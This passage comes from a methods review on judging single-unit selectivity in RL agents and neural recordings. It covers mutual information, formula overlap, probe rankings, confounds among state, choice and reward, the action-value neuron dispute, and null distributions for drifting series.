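| CNN | 4.2% | 7.5% | 63.3% | 25.0% |
| LSTM | 3.6% | 3.3% | 66.0% | 27.1% |

A unit in the "both" column does not necessarily distinguish left from right. Its activity carries information about direction if it rises with coherence for one direction and falls for the other, but reflects only the strength of the motion if it rises for both, as it does in one of the paper's example units. The table doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show how many units track direction.

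The LSTM score also can't distinguish a unit that accumulates evidence from one that copies the current input, because both would change more at first when coherence is high. Plots of activity over time provide better evidence for accumulation. An example LSTM unit's activity rose gradually before the response, while the corresponding unit in an agent without a recurrent layer changed only on the last step.

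### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about a variable:

I = Σ p(a, v) log₂ [p(a, v) / (p(a) p(v))]

The sum covers every combination of activation level a and variable value v. Before looking at the example unit, the analyst has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the last trial was a win. The unit is "on" after 75% of wins and 25% of losses, so knowing whether it is on reduces the uncertainty by 0.185 bits, to about 0.815. Knowing the exact activation would reduce it by about 0.26 bits, so the threshold discards nearly a third of the information.

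Mutual information can detect relationships that the other scores miss. If a unit's activation is always 0.5 after a loss, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability after a win, it identifies the outcome perfectly and carries 1 bit, but its selectivity index, d′ and correlation are all zero, and its AUC is 0.5.

The difference also matters for variables with several values. Suppose a task has four equally common hidden states, and a unit's activation is exactly 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 depending on the state. The activation identifies the state, so it carries 2 bits of information, but the unit's selectivity index is only 0.5. A unit that is 1 in one state and 0 in the other three has an index of 1 but carries only 0.81 bits. In image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, lowered the units' selectivity index but raised their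 mutual information. The index was also a poor predictor of how much silencing a unit reduced the network's performance.

However, mutual information is hard to estimate from limited data. The analyst usually has to sort activations into bins, and chance differences between bins inflate the estimate. With 20 bins and 100 trials, a unit unrelated to the outcome would score about 0.14 bits on average, not far below the example unit's 0.185.

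### Overlap with a logical formula

The Jaccard overlap compares the set of steps on which a unit is on with the set on which some statement is true. It divides the number of steps in both sets by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

A is the set of steps where the unit is on, and C is the set where the statement is true. The statement can be any logical formula, so the method can describe a unit that responds to a combination of conditions.

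Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents that play Blackjack and LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They divided each continuous variable, such as height or speed, into four ranges, with cut-offs where the agent's value estimate changed most, and turned each range into a true-or-false statement. They then searched for the combination of statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the states in which each neuron was active.

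In LunarLander, neuron 19 matched "both legs are touching the ground" with an overlap of 0.984. Neuron 41 reached 0.999 with a longer formula involving rotation, sideways speed, height and the right leg, and neuron 9 reached 0.840. In Blackjack, the five reported neurons scored between 0.60 and 0.92. The highest-scoring one matched hands totaling 17 to 21.

A high overlap can mean little if the unit is active most of the time. The two-armed agent wins about 71% of its trials, so a broken unit that is always on would have an overlap of about 0.71 with "the last trial was a win", higher than the example unit's 0.68. Jiang and colleagues excluded units that were active in fewer than 5% of states, but they set no upper limit.

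Neuron 41 may be a case of this. Its formula is true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the sideways speed is between −0.34 and 0.48, among other conditions, which probably covers much of an ordinary flight. Similarly, one Blackjack neuron scored 0.89 with the formula "the total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. Reporting how often each neuron is active would make these scores easier to judge. Neuron 19's match is more convincing because both legs touch the ground only at the end of a flight.

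Jiang and colleagues also ran a test they call causal validation. When the spacecraft was to the right of the landing pad, neuron 5 was active and the agent fired its left engine. When they moved the spacecraft to the left, the neuron's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent switched to its main engine. In Blackjack, changing the player's total from 20 to 14 turned off neuron 28 and changed the action from "stick" to "hit".

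These tests change the input, and a different position or hand affects many neurons at once, any of which could have changed the action. The results support the claim that the neuron responds to the condition in its formula, but they do not show that it drives the action, which would require intervening on the neuron itself.

Neuron 28 connects to the value of "stick" with a weight of 0.37 and to the value of "hit" with a weight of 0.16. Its activation is 2.04 when the hand totals 20, so it adds about 0.43 to the value of "stick" relative to "hit". Whether this decides the action depends on the difference between the two values without the neuron's contribution.

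### Ranking units by probe weights

An analyst can score all the units in a layer together by training a linear probe, which predicts the variable from a weighted sum of their activations, and then ranking the units by the size of their weights. Researchers have also used this approach to look for value neurons in language models.

A unit can have a large probe weight without tracking the variable. Suppose unit A's activation is the sum of the last reward and the agent's confidence, while unit B's is confidence alone. A probe for reward can subtract B from A, which gives B a weight as large as A's even though B may be unrelated to reward. Weights also depend on scale, because a unit with small activations needs a larger weight to affect the probe's output as much as a unit with large activations.

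Researchers usually evaluate such rankings by retraining the probe on only the top-ranked units and treating its accuracy as a measure of the ranking's quality. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two further faults in this method, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender in two multilingual language models, each with 768 units per layer.

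Judging a ranking of units by the accuracy of a probe that uses the top-ranked ones confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov compared a linear probe with one that assumes normally distributed activations, and gave each probe several rankings, including random and reversed ones. In some cases, each probe was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe was with its own ranking. Accuracy could therefore depend more on the choice of probe than on the choice of units. For small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own.

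The other fault is to confuse information that the units encode with information that the model uses. To examine use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of top-ranked units and checked whether the model's predicted word changed in the intended way, for example from "makes" to "made". They moved each unit from its mean for one grammatical value towards its mean for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. The ranking that did best in the probing tests for small sets of units did worse here than a simple ranking by the difference between class means:

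score of a unit = Σ |mean for value z − mean for value z′|

The sum covers all pairs of values. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the activations of the top 50 units in this ranking changed the word's gender and nothing else about it in 37% of predictions. Setting the same 50 units to zero almost never changed the prediction.

The result supports the distinction between encoded and used information, but it probably overstates how well the simple ranking works. This ranking selects the units with the largest differences between their means, and the intervention moves each unit in proportion to that difference. The simple ranking therefore produces the largest changes to the activations, which could explain part of its advantage.

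### Plots sorted by peak activity

To show many units at once, researchers often draw a heatmap with one row per unit and one column per time step or position. They scale each row to its own maximum and sort the rows by where the maximum falls. The sorted rows form a diagonal band, which suggests that the units become active one after another.

Sorting each row by the position of its maximum can produce this diagonal band even in a table of random numbers, because every row has a maximum somewhere. *Neuronal activation sequences in lateral prefrontal cortex encode visuospatial working memory* acknowledges this possibility and uses shuffled recordings as a check.

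A simple safeguard is to order the units using one half of the data and plot the other half in that order. Peaks caused by noise will not recur in the same places, so the diagonal disappears unless the units have consistent preferences. For an agent, each half should consist of whole episodes. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* reports this check with three different splits of the trials. The results were noisier, but the researchers could still decode time from the neurons better than chance.

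Another option is to shift each neuron's activity by a random amount of time and repeat the analysis. *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum* did this with recordings from rats during delays of different lengths. In the shifted data, the order in which neurons peaked during 10-second delays did not correlate with their order during 5-second delays.

Shilova and colleagues made peak-sorted heatmaps of their agent's units along paths through the maze, but they do not describe sorting the units on one half of the data and plotting the other half, so the diagonal in those plots is weak evidence that different units prefer different parts of a path. They also averaged the absolute value of each activation, so a unit at −0.8 looks the same as one at 0.8.

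Even a diagonal that still appears in held-out data may not come mainly from training, since an untrained network could also have activation peaks that recur whenever the agent takes the same path. Making the same plot for an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the pattern is due to training.

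## Telling latent state, reward and action apart

A high selectivity score shows that a unit's activation varies with a variable, but in a trained agent several variables are correlated. For example, a unit that tracks only the chosen action can appear to track latent state. Analysts can separate these variables statistically, by comparing selected trials, or by changing what happens to the agent.

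### Why the variables correlate

In the two-armed task, the state s and the choice a each take the values +1 and −1 equally often over many trials. The correlation between them is therefore the average of their product, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The agent picks the good arm on 85% of trials, so

corr(a, s) = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70

The product a × r shows which arm the outcome favours. It is +1 after a win on arm +1 or a loss on arm −1, and both are more likely when s = +1. If the agent picks the good arm, it wins with probability 0.8, and the product equals s. If it picks the bad arm, it loses with probability 0.8, and the product again equals s. The match is therefore 80% however well the agent plays:

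corr(a × r, s) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

Reward alone is uncorrelated with s because the agent wins equally often in both states. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 trials.

| Choice a | Reward r | Trials with s = +1 | Trials with s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3,400 | 150 |
| +1 | −1 | 850 | 600 |
| −1 | +1 | 150 | 3,400 |
| −1 | −1 | 600 | 850 |

A unit that only copies the choice has a correlation of 0.70 with the state and an AUC of 0.85. If further training raised the agent's accuracy to 95%, the correlation would rise to 0.90 without any change in the unit.

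### Regression and partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two variables agree once a third has explained what it can of both. For a unit u, with the choice as the third variable, it is

ρ(u, s | a) = (ρᵤₛ − ρᵤₐρₐₛ) / √((1 − ρᵤₐ²)(1 − ρₐₛ²))

Suppose u is a noisy copy of the choice and correlates with it at 0.9. Its correlation with the state is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the numerator is zero and the apparent state coding disappears.

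Controlling for the choice alone is not enough. A unit that is a noisy copy of a × r, again at 0.9, correlates with the state at 0.54. With the choice held constant, the partial correlation is still 0.42, although the unit stores only the last outcome. Multiple regression can include all the candidates together:

u = b₀ + b₁a + b₂r + b₃(a × r) + b₄ · belief + error

Here the analyst records u at the step after the outcome, and the belief includes that outcome. If b₄ differs from zero, the unit varies with the belief even after accounting for the last trial, which suggests that the unit also reflects earlier outcomes.

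The equation leaves out the true state, s, because the belief already contains all the information about it available to the network. Once the belief is in the regression as a probability, adding s should give a coefficient of about zero for every unit. A clearly non-zero coefficient suggests a misaligned log or an input that leaks the state.

Regression estimates become less precise as the variables become more correlated. If the other variables explain a fraction R² of one variable's variance, estimating its coefficient equally precisely takes about 1/(1 − R²) times as many trials as it would if the variables were uncorrelated. For two variables, that is about twice as many trials at a correlation of 0.70 and about ten times as many at 0.95.

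The sampled choice is a noisy measure of the agent's preference, so a unit that tracks the probability of choosing arm +1 will still vary with the belief after the analyst controls for the choice. Adding the logged policy probability to the regression helps, but if the policy depends only on the belief, the probability and the belief may be almost interchangeable as predictors. The analyst then needs a task in which the agent takes the same action under different beliefs, or different actions under the same belief. In the tiger task of Kuo and colleagues, for example, an agent may listen several times while its belief shifts towards one door, so a unit that changes over those steps can't be tracking the chosen action alone.

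### Matched trials

The analyst can also compare only trials that differ in one variable. In the table of counts, this means comparing the unit's activation between s = +1 and s = −1 within each row, then combining the four results. A unit that copies a, r or a × r shows no difference within any row, but a unit that tracks the belief does, because the evidence from earlier trials still tends to favour the true state.

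Matching reduces precision because some combinations are rare. After a win on arm +1, only 150 of 3,550 trials have s = −1. If the unit's activations are equally variable in every row, a matched comparison from 10,000 trials is about as precise as an unmatched one from 4,000. Losses provide most of the information because they are more evenly divided between the two states.

Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, used this method on recordings from 139 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to centre a stimulus that appeared on the left or right of a screen. The mice were right on about 81% of trials, so their choices correlated with the stimulus side at roughly 0.63. To separate the effects of stimulus and choice, the researchers compared each neuron's spike counts only between trials that differed in one task variable and matched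 on the others.

With this control, 0.5% of neurons followed the stimulus side just after it appeared, and 4% followed the choice just before the wheel moved. The stimulus figure may be low partly because some neurons respond to other parts of the visual field. Meshulam and colleagues also decoded the stimulus side from whole groups of neurons without matching the trials. That analysis identified more brain regions, but they warn that some of these might encode the choice instead.

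Matching can't separate variables that always occur together. Most brain regions responded when mice received a reward, but the mice also licked each time, so the response could reflect the licking. An analyst has the same problem if an agent's screen flashes with every reward.

### Forced choices and altered histories

The analyst can also remove the correlation between choice and state by replacing each sampled action with a random arm and giving that arm to the network as its previous action. The correlation between a and s then falls from 0.70 to zero, and a, r and a × r become uncorrelated with one another. However, a × r still correlates with s at 0.60, because that correlation comes from the task rather than from the agent's skill.

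Forced choices also separate the action the agent preferred from the action taken. If the agent prefers arm −1 but is forced to take arm +1, the activations of a unit that tracks the preference and a unit that copies the previous-action input should change in opposite directions.

The intervention may put the agent in situations it never encountered in training, such as a long run of pulls on an arm it would normally avoid. This is less of a concern if its training included forced steps. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained an agent on episodes that began with five forced pulls of each arm, then allowed 20 free pulls. The design copied an experiment on rats, but it would also suit a study of single units.

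In an artificial agent, unlike in an animal, the analyst can also replay the same step with a different reward. With a recurrent network, the analyst saves the memory before an outcome, runs the next step with a win, restores the memory, and runs the step again with a loss. The history, weights and choice are identical, so any difference in a unit's activation is an effect of the reward input. With a transformer, the analyst edits the reward in the context and reruns the network.

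The next table applies this to the example from the introduction. After a win on arm +1, the belief that s = +1 is 0.79. The analyst then runs all four versions of the second trial. The last three columns show the values for three idealised units.

| Second choice | Second reward | Copies the choice | Copies the reward | Tracks the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.92 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.48 |
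| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.48 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.92 |

The belief unit responds to the combination of choice and reward, but to neither alone. A unit that copies a × r would show the same pattern. To distinguish them, the analyst changes the first reward instead and keeps the win on arm +1 in the second trial. The belief falls from 0.92 to 0.52, while the copy of a × r stays the same.

The analyst can't flip the latent state s in this way, because changing s while keeping the observations, choices and rewards the same leaves every activation unchanged.

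### Reward sign, magnitude, value and prediction error

Several reward variables also tend to rise together, and the original two-armed task can't separate them all. Its rewards are always +1 or −1, so their magnitude never varies. The table uses a wider range of rewards and expectations.

| Expected reward | Reward received | Sign | Magnitude | Value before the outcome | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
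| 0 | +1 | + | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | +3 | + | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 0 | −1 | − | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| +2 | +1 | + | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | + | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | − | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The analyst separates sign from magnitude by varying the size of a positive reward, then comparing gains and losses of equal size. A value unit varies with the expected reward before the outcome arrives. A prediction-error unit responds after the outcome, and its response to a given reward shrinks as the expected reward rises. In the original task, a prediction-error unit would respond more to the win on trial 1 (error 1.00) than to the win on trial 2 (error 0.65).

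Regressing a unit's activation on both the reward r and the earlier expectation V can detect a reward prediction error. The error is r − V, so the two coefficients have opposite signs. The signs also distinguish the error from a value estimate that the agent has just updated. If the update moves the old value a fraction α of the way towards the reward, the new value is (1 − α)V + αr, and both coefficients are positive.

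Fully expected outcomes provide a stricter test. Dopamine neurons don't respond to a fully predicted reward, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. Their firing rate can't fall below zero, which limits their response to outcomes that are worse than expected. An artificial unit whose activation can't be negative has the same limit, so a network may need separate units for positive and negative prediction errors.

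*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* sets out three formal requirements for an error signal, one of which is that a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss produce the same response. The researchers found such a signal in the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, peaking 320 milliseconds after the outcome. Equal responses are hard to confirm in noisy recordings, because a real difference may be too small to detect. In an agent, the analyst can measure the difference directly by rerunning the network.

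Value can also be confused with variables other than reward, such as position. If reward is always in one place, value depends on position, and a unit that responds to positions near the reward will correlate with value. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* tested for this in position-tuned neurons in the mouse cortex. Of these neurons, 22.9% correlated significantly with value, but 17.9% would have if their preferred positions had been spread evenly over the arena. Most of the apparent value coding could therefore come from position alone.

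### A recurrent agent with 48 units

Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the prefrontal cortex works by meta-reinforcement learning, with dopamine as the training signal. They built LSTM agents based on this idea and used partial correlation to look for units similar to neurons in the animal studies.

In most of their experiments, the agent had 48 LSTM units and received the current observation, its previous action and its previous reward. The policy and the value estimate were both computed from the same 48 outputs. In one task, it chose between left and right, and each option became more likely to pay the longer the agent left it alone:

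p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

Here p₀ is the option's base probability and n is the number of trials since the agent last chose it. The two base probabilities always summed to 0.5. After about 15,000 training episodes, Wang and Kurth-Nelson fixed the weights and ran 500 test episodes.

They calculated partial correlations between each unit's activity at the start of a trial and four variables: the previous action, the previous reward, the product of the two, and the value of the left option. They found units that encoded each variable. They report that coding of the upcoming action was "ubiquitous" across units and generally stronger than coding of the other variables, but they don't plot this result.

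They based the task on *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons* (Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues, 2016), a study of 205 neurons recorded in monkeys choosing between two pictures. Of 1,222 responses in different parts of the trial, 7% related to the last choice, 9% to the last outcome and 6% to their combination. These percentages count significant responses, while the agent's results are correlation strengths, so the similarity is only qualitative. As a control, the pictures in the monkey study swapped sides at random, so until the pictures appeared, a neuron's activity couldn't reflect a planned movement to the left or right.

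The evidence for value units in the agent is weaker than the evidence for units that track past events. The four variables in the partial correlations don't include the upcoming action, which partly depends on the value of the left option. The values of the two options also correlated at −0.95, so the researchers tested only one. A unit that tracked the difference between the two values, and therefore the agent's preference, would look almost the same as one that tracked the value of the left option.

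The widespread action coding follows from the design. With two actions, the policy depends on the difference between their output scores, which is a weighted sum of the units:

z = Σ dᵢhᵢ + constant

Here dᵢ is the difference between unit i's weights to the two actions. The variance of the agent's preference z equals Σ dᵢ · cov(hᵢ, z), so if the preference varies, some units must covary with it. Suppose all 48 units were independent and contributed equally. Each would correlate with the preference at 1/√48, or about 0.14. Over 10,000 independent trials, that correlation gives a t-value of about 15, so every unit would pass a significance test for action coding even though none had a special role in the choice.

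The same applies to other agents whose policy comes directly from the recorded layer. For example, Kuo and colleagues' agent computes both its action scores and its value estimate from a layer of 32 units. Finding action units in such a layer is not very informative unless some are much more selective than this baseline. One way to reduce the overlap is to give the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson did in the forced-pull experiment.

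In another experiment, Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for a latent variable, volatility, which is how often the reward probabilities change. In one half of each 200-trial test episode, the better arm stayed the same, and in the other half, the arms swapped roles every 25 trials. They regressed each unit's activity on the true volatility, coded as 0 or 1, along with the previous reward, the next action and the current reward probability. They corrected the significance threshold for testing 48 units.

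On average, 37% of units, or about 18 of the 48, tracked volatility. Leaving out the other variables barely changed this share, so they are unlikely to explain it. But volatility changed only once per episode, so a unit whose activity drifted slowly for some other reason might also appear to track it. The researchers used the true volatility rather than an ideal observer's estimate, partly because early in an episode the estimate mostly reflected the outcomes so far.

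Wang and Kurth-Nelson also used regression to separate two kinds of prediction error. In their two-step task, each first action usually led to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and one state was rewarded far more often. A "model-free" learner credits the reward to the action it took, while a "model-based" learner takes into account which state that action usually leads to. The agent's errors, calculated from its value output, matched the model-based errors with an r² of 0.89. Because the two learners' errors correlate, the researchers then removed from the model-free errors everything that the model-based ones could predict. The remainder explained almost none of the agent's errors. This is strong evidence about the value output of the one network they analysed, but it doesn't identify any unit that encodes the error.

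### Policy units that look like value units

Neuroscientists disagree about the overlap between value and policy. Researchers reported "action-value neurons" in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in choosing actions. Such a neuron tracks the expected reward of one action, whether or not the animal chooses it. The usual test is to regress a neuron's spike count on the values of both actions, Q₁ and Q₂, and count it as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant.

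Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested this method on a simulated learner that never computes action values. The learner stores one number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵂ). It becomes more likely to repeat an action after a reward and less likely after a failure. The researchers simulated neurons whose firing depended only on this probability and random noise, estimated Q₁ and Q₂ from the learner's behaviour, as an experimenter would, and ran the usual test.

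Although none of the neurons encoded an action value, 38% were classified as action-value neurons, compared with 9.5% expected by chance. Only 14% had significant coefficients of opposite sign on both values, the pattern expected of a policy neuron. The neurons tracked choice probability, which rises with Q₁ − Q₂, so each was related to both values. With noisy data, however, often only one coefficient is significant, and the test then treats the other as zero when the data may be too noisy to reveal an effect.

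Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helped, and 36% of neurons still passed. Excluding every neuron that correlated significantly with choice left 24%. A single choice is a poor estimate of the underlying choice probability, so controlling for the choice leaves much of the policy signal.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest using the sum and difference of the two values instead:

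b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(Q₁ − Q₂)

A policy neuron depends only on the difference between the action values, while a state-value neuron, which tracks the overall value of the situation, depends only on their sum. An action-value neuron depends on both, so it must pass a significance test for each. In simulations, this method identified 32% of true action-value neurons and misclassified 5% of policy neurons as action-value neurons, the rate expected by chance.

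The method requires the two values to have equal variance, or their sum and difference will correlate. The task should mix different reward probabilities from trial to trial. The analyst should use those probabilities rather than estimated values, and only after learning has settled. Even then, a neuron could follow some other combination, such as 2Q₁ − Q₂, and pass both tests.

The two-armed task does not meet these conditions at all. The expected rewards of its arms sum to zero on every trial, so no regression can separate action value from policy. The analyst would need a task such as the bandits of Kuo and colleagues, in which each arm has its own switching state. An artificial unit has no spiking noise, but its responses to other task variables can hide a real coefficient much as that noise would.

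In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied with a new analysis of their recordings from rats and monkeys. If the supposed action-value neurons tracked only policy, their activity would follow the difference between the action values but not their sum. Depending on the brain area, 26% to 63% of the action-value neurons in rats also followed the sum, 13% to 43% followed the difference, and 6% to 25% followed both. At most 23% responded to action value alone. The researchers conclude that in most of these areas the same neurons carry several of these signals, which is known as mixed selectivity.

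These percentages still depend on which coefficients cross a threshold, so Shin and colleagues also plotted each neuron's two coefficients as a point and analysed its direction from the origin. Action-value neurons lie near the axes, state-value neurons near the diagonal where the coefficients are equal, and policy neurons near the diagonal where they are equal in size but opposite in sign. In all eight rat areas, neurons represented the sum of the two action values more strongly than the difference, which is hard to explain if they encode only policy. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex represented the difference more strongly.

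The reply also supports part of the criticism. In five of the eight rat areas, the sum and difference of the action values were together represented more strongly than the individual values, so labelling a neuron "action value" because one coefficient is significant would often mislead. Plotting both coefficients for every unit in an agent would show whether units cluster along these lines or spread between them, which can't be determined by counting significant units.

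## Testing a unit's selectivity against chance

A unit unrelated to a task variable will rarely score exactly zero. To judge a score, the analyst needs a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores the unit would get if it were unrelated to the variable. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme under that distribution. Standard formulas derive the null distribution by assuming that trials are independent, but steps within an episode are not, so these formulas usually fail for agents.

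### Slow units and slow variables

In the two-armed task, the hidden state flips on 2% of trials, so its correlation with its own value k trials earlier is 0.96ᵏ. Suppose a unit's activation is unrelated to the state but drifts at the same pace. If the state stays at +1 for fifty trials and the activation happens to be high throughout, a regression treats this as fifty separate agreements, although it is closer to a single agreement.

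The number of independent trials that the data are really worth is roughly

n_eff = n(1 − φᵤφₛ) / (1 + φᵤφₛ)

Here φᵤ and φₛ are the correlations of the unit and the state with their own values one trial earlier. If both are 0.96, 10,000 trials carry about as much information as 410 independent ones. The t-values of unrelated units then spread about five times as widely as the formula assumes, and 69% of these units pass a test that should pass only 5%. The problem arises only when both series change slowly. If the task drew a new state independently on every trial, φₛ would be zero and the effective sample size would be the full 10,000.

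Collecting more trials doesn't help, because n_eff grows in proportion to the number of trials the test assumes. More data makes the problem worse for a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. An LSTM unit that keeps its forget gate near 1 and adds up noisy inputs behaves much like a random walk.

Statisticians have known since the 1920s that independent random walks often correlate strongly. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of 2,000 steps and found correlations beyond ±0.5 in about 40% of them. Replacing the values with their ranks barely helped. At this length, the usual test for a rank correlation rejects independence when the correlation exceeds 0.044 in magnitude, which happened for about 94% of the pairs. Using longer series lowers that threshold without shrinking the correlations.

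Shuffling the trials fails for a related reason. It removes the drift, so the null distribution describes series that change quickly and seldom correlate by chance. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, tested pairs of independent walks against shuffled copies, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. At a nominal 5% level, the test wrongly rejected independence in 94% of pairs with 100 steps and in all pairs with 500 or 2,000. When they tested the walks' individual steps, which are independent of one another, the rate was about 5%.

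### The dispute over action-value neurons

The same problem affected the search for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that neurons unrelated to the task can pass the usual test for action value, as policy neurons can. They simulated a learner that chose between two actions over four blocks, about 174 trials in all. The reward probabilities changed only between blocks, so the learner's action values rose and fell slowly. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, and paired each neuron with the action values from a randomly chosen session.

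The usual regression classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It detected the same percentage of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so counting significant neurons could not distinguish the two populations.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found similar results with real neurons when they regressed recordings from two unrelated experiments on the simulated action values. The test selected 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of blocks did not lower the false-positive rate. Neither shuffling spike counts within each block nor adding earlier spike counts to the regression, both corrections from earlier studies, solved the problem.

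One proposal is to build the null distribution from other sessions. The analyst regresses a neuron's spike counts on the action values from its own session, then on those from every other session. The neuron passes only if the t-value from its own session is more extreme than 95% of the others. The action values from other sessions change just as slowly, so they can also match the spike counts by accident, and the threshold rises to account for this.

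About 10% of the random-walk neurons passed this test, as expected by chance, but only 29% of the true action-value neurons did. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied it to 214 neurons from rat basal ganglia, the share classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The drop shows that the original percentage was not reliable evidence, but the neurons may still carry a value signal, since the test misses most true action-value neurons.

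Changing the task works better. In another simulation, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein randomly mixed trials of four cues, each with its own pair of reward probabilities. Regressing activity in late trials on these probabilities classified 59% of the true action-value neurons and 8.5% of the random-walk neurons as representing action value. Using the learner's estimated values instead would not work, because they still carry over from trial to trial.

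Shin and colleagues also addressed slow drift in their reply, using their recordings from 27 rats. They first checked several tests on simulated neurons that drifted but had no relation to value. An ordinary t-test selected more than 10% of these neurons, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5%. The rate stayed near 5% for four tests that replaced either the behaviour or the neural activity with surrogate data, and for a regression that included spike counts from the three previous trials.

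That regression succeeded, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that adding earlier spike counts was not enough. The difference probably comes from the simulated neurons. Shin and colleagues generated each neuron's rate as 0.8 times its previous value plus noise, so its correlation with its own past falls to about a tenth within ten trials. Earlier counts can account for much of such short-lived drift. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's random walks kept drifting over tens of trials, about as slowly as action values change.

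In the real recordings, three of the four surrogate tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, which paired neurons with other sessions, found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues argue that comparing neurons with action values from other sessions was too strict a test for their experiment. The better side always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials in every session, so the action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A neuron that really tracked value would therefore also correlate strongly with values from other sessions, which raises the threshold it has to pass.

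This explains how the test can miss real signals, and it makes the results from areas that still passed more convincing. The reply is good evidence that some value signals are more than slow drift, but it doesn't show that the original percentages were right.

### Ways to build the null distribution

The tests in this dispute, and others like them, all keep some features of the data and randomise the rest.

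| Test | What the analyst compares the unit with | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Episode swap | The variable from another episode | Episodes are independent and follow the same rules |
| Pseudosession | A newly simulated sequence of the variable | The simulation matches the process that produced the variable |
| Time shift | The same sequence, moved in time | The shifted series is stationary |
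| Phase randomisation | A synthetic series with the same mix of frequencies | The original series is stationary, linear and Gaussian |
| Conditional randomisation | Values redrawn to fit the recorded choices and rewards | The task's random rules are known |

A series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time.

The choice of test can greatly change the result. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of generating a null distribution, using brain recordings from 121 people listening to a story. Shuffling gave by far the narrowest null distribution, and so the easiest threshold to pass. Circular shifts within five-second windows gave a distribution with a nonzero mean, because small shifts left the sound and the brain response partly aligned.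 They preferred to pair each response with a real stretch of sound from elsewhere in the story. They also recommend checking that the null correlations average zero, which is quick to do for any of these tests.

**Episode swaps.** An episode swap keeps everything about how a unit and a variable change within an episode, including trends. If a unit rises steadily as the agent's memory fills, it does so in the null distribution too. Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, extends the method to confounding variables. Let Y be a unit's activation, X the belief and Z the agent's choice. For each pair of episodes i and j of equal length, the analyst removes from Yᵢ everything that a linear combination of Zᵢ and Zⱼ can predict. The score for episode i is then

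Gᵢ = average over j of [ρ(Xᵢ, remaining Yᵢ) − ρ(Xⱼ, remaining Yᵢ)]

where ρ is a correlation or another measure of association. If the unit tracks the belief only through the choice, the scores average zero across episodes, which a t-test can check if their distribution is roughly symmetric. The analyst must remove both Zᵢ and Zⱼ. In Harris's example, removing only Zᵢ produced a significant negative correlation where none existed.

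**Pseudosessions.** A pseudosession test needs only one real recording, but the analyst must be able to simulate the variable. Shin and colleagues had to simulate their rats' choices with a fitted learning model, so the null distribution lacked any behaviour that the model missed. An analyst studying an artificial agent has the agent and the environment's code, and can run as many new episodes as the test requires. Each pseudosession is then a real episode, and the test becomes an episode swap.

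A time-shift test can work with a single long episode. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020), the analyst scores the middle section of one series against the other at every shift from −N to N steps. Let m be the number of shifts, including zero, with scores at least as high as the score at zero shift. If the series are unrelated and the shifted one is stationary, the probability of getting m or lower is at most m/(N + 1). The more obvious formula, m/(2N + 1), is accurate only for large N and can understate the probability by half.

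With N = 19, the unshifted score must be the highest of the 39 to reach the 5% level. Harris simulated 1,000 pairs of slowly switching binary series, and the test gave 10 false positives among independent pairs and detected 869 related pairs.

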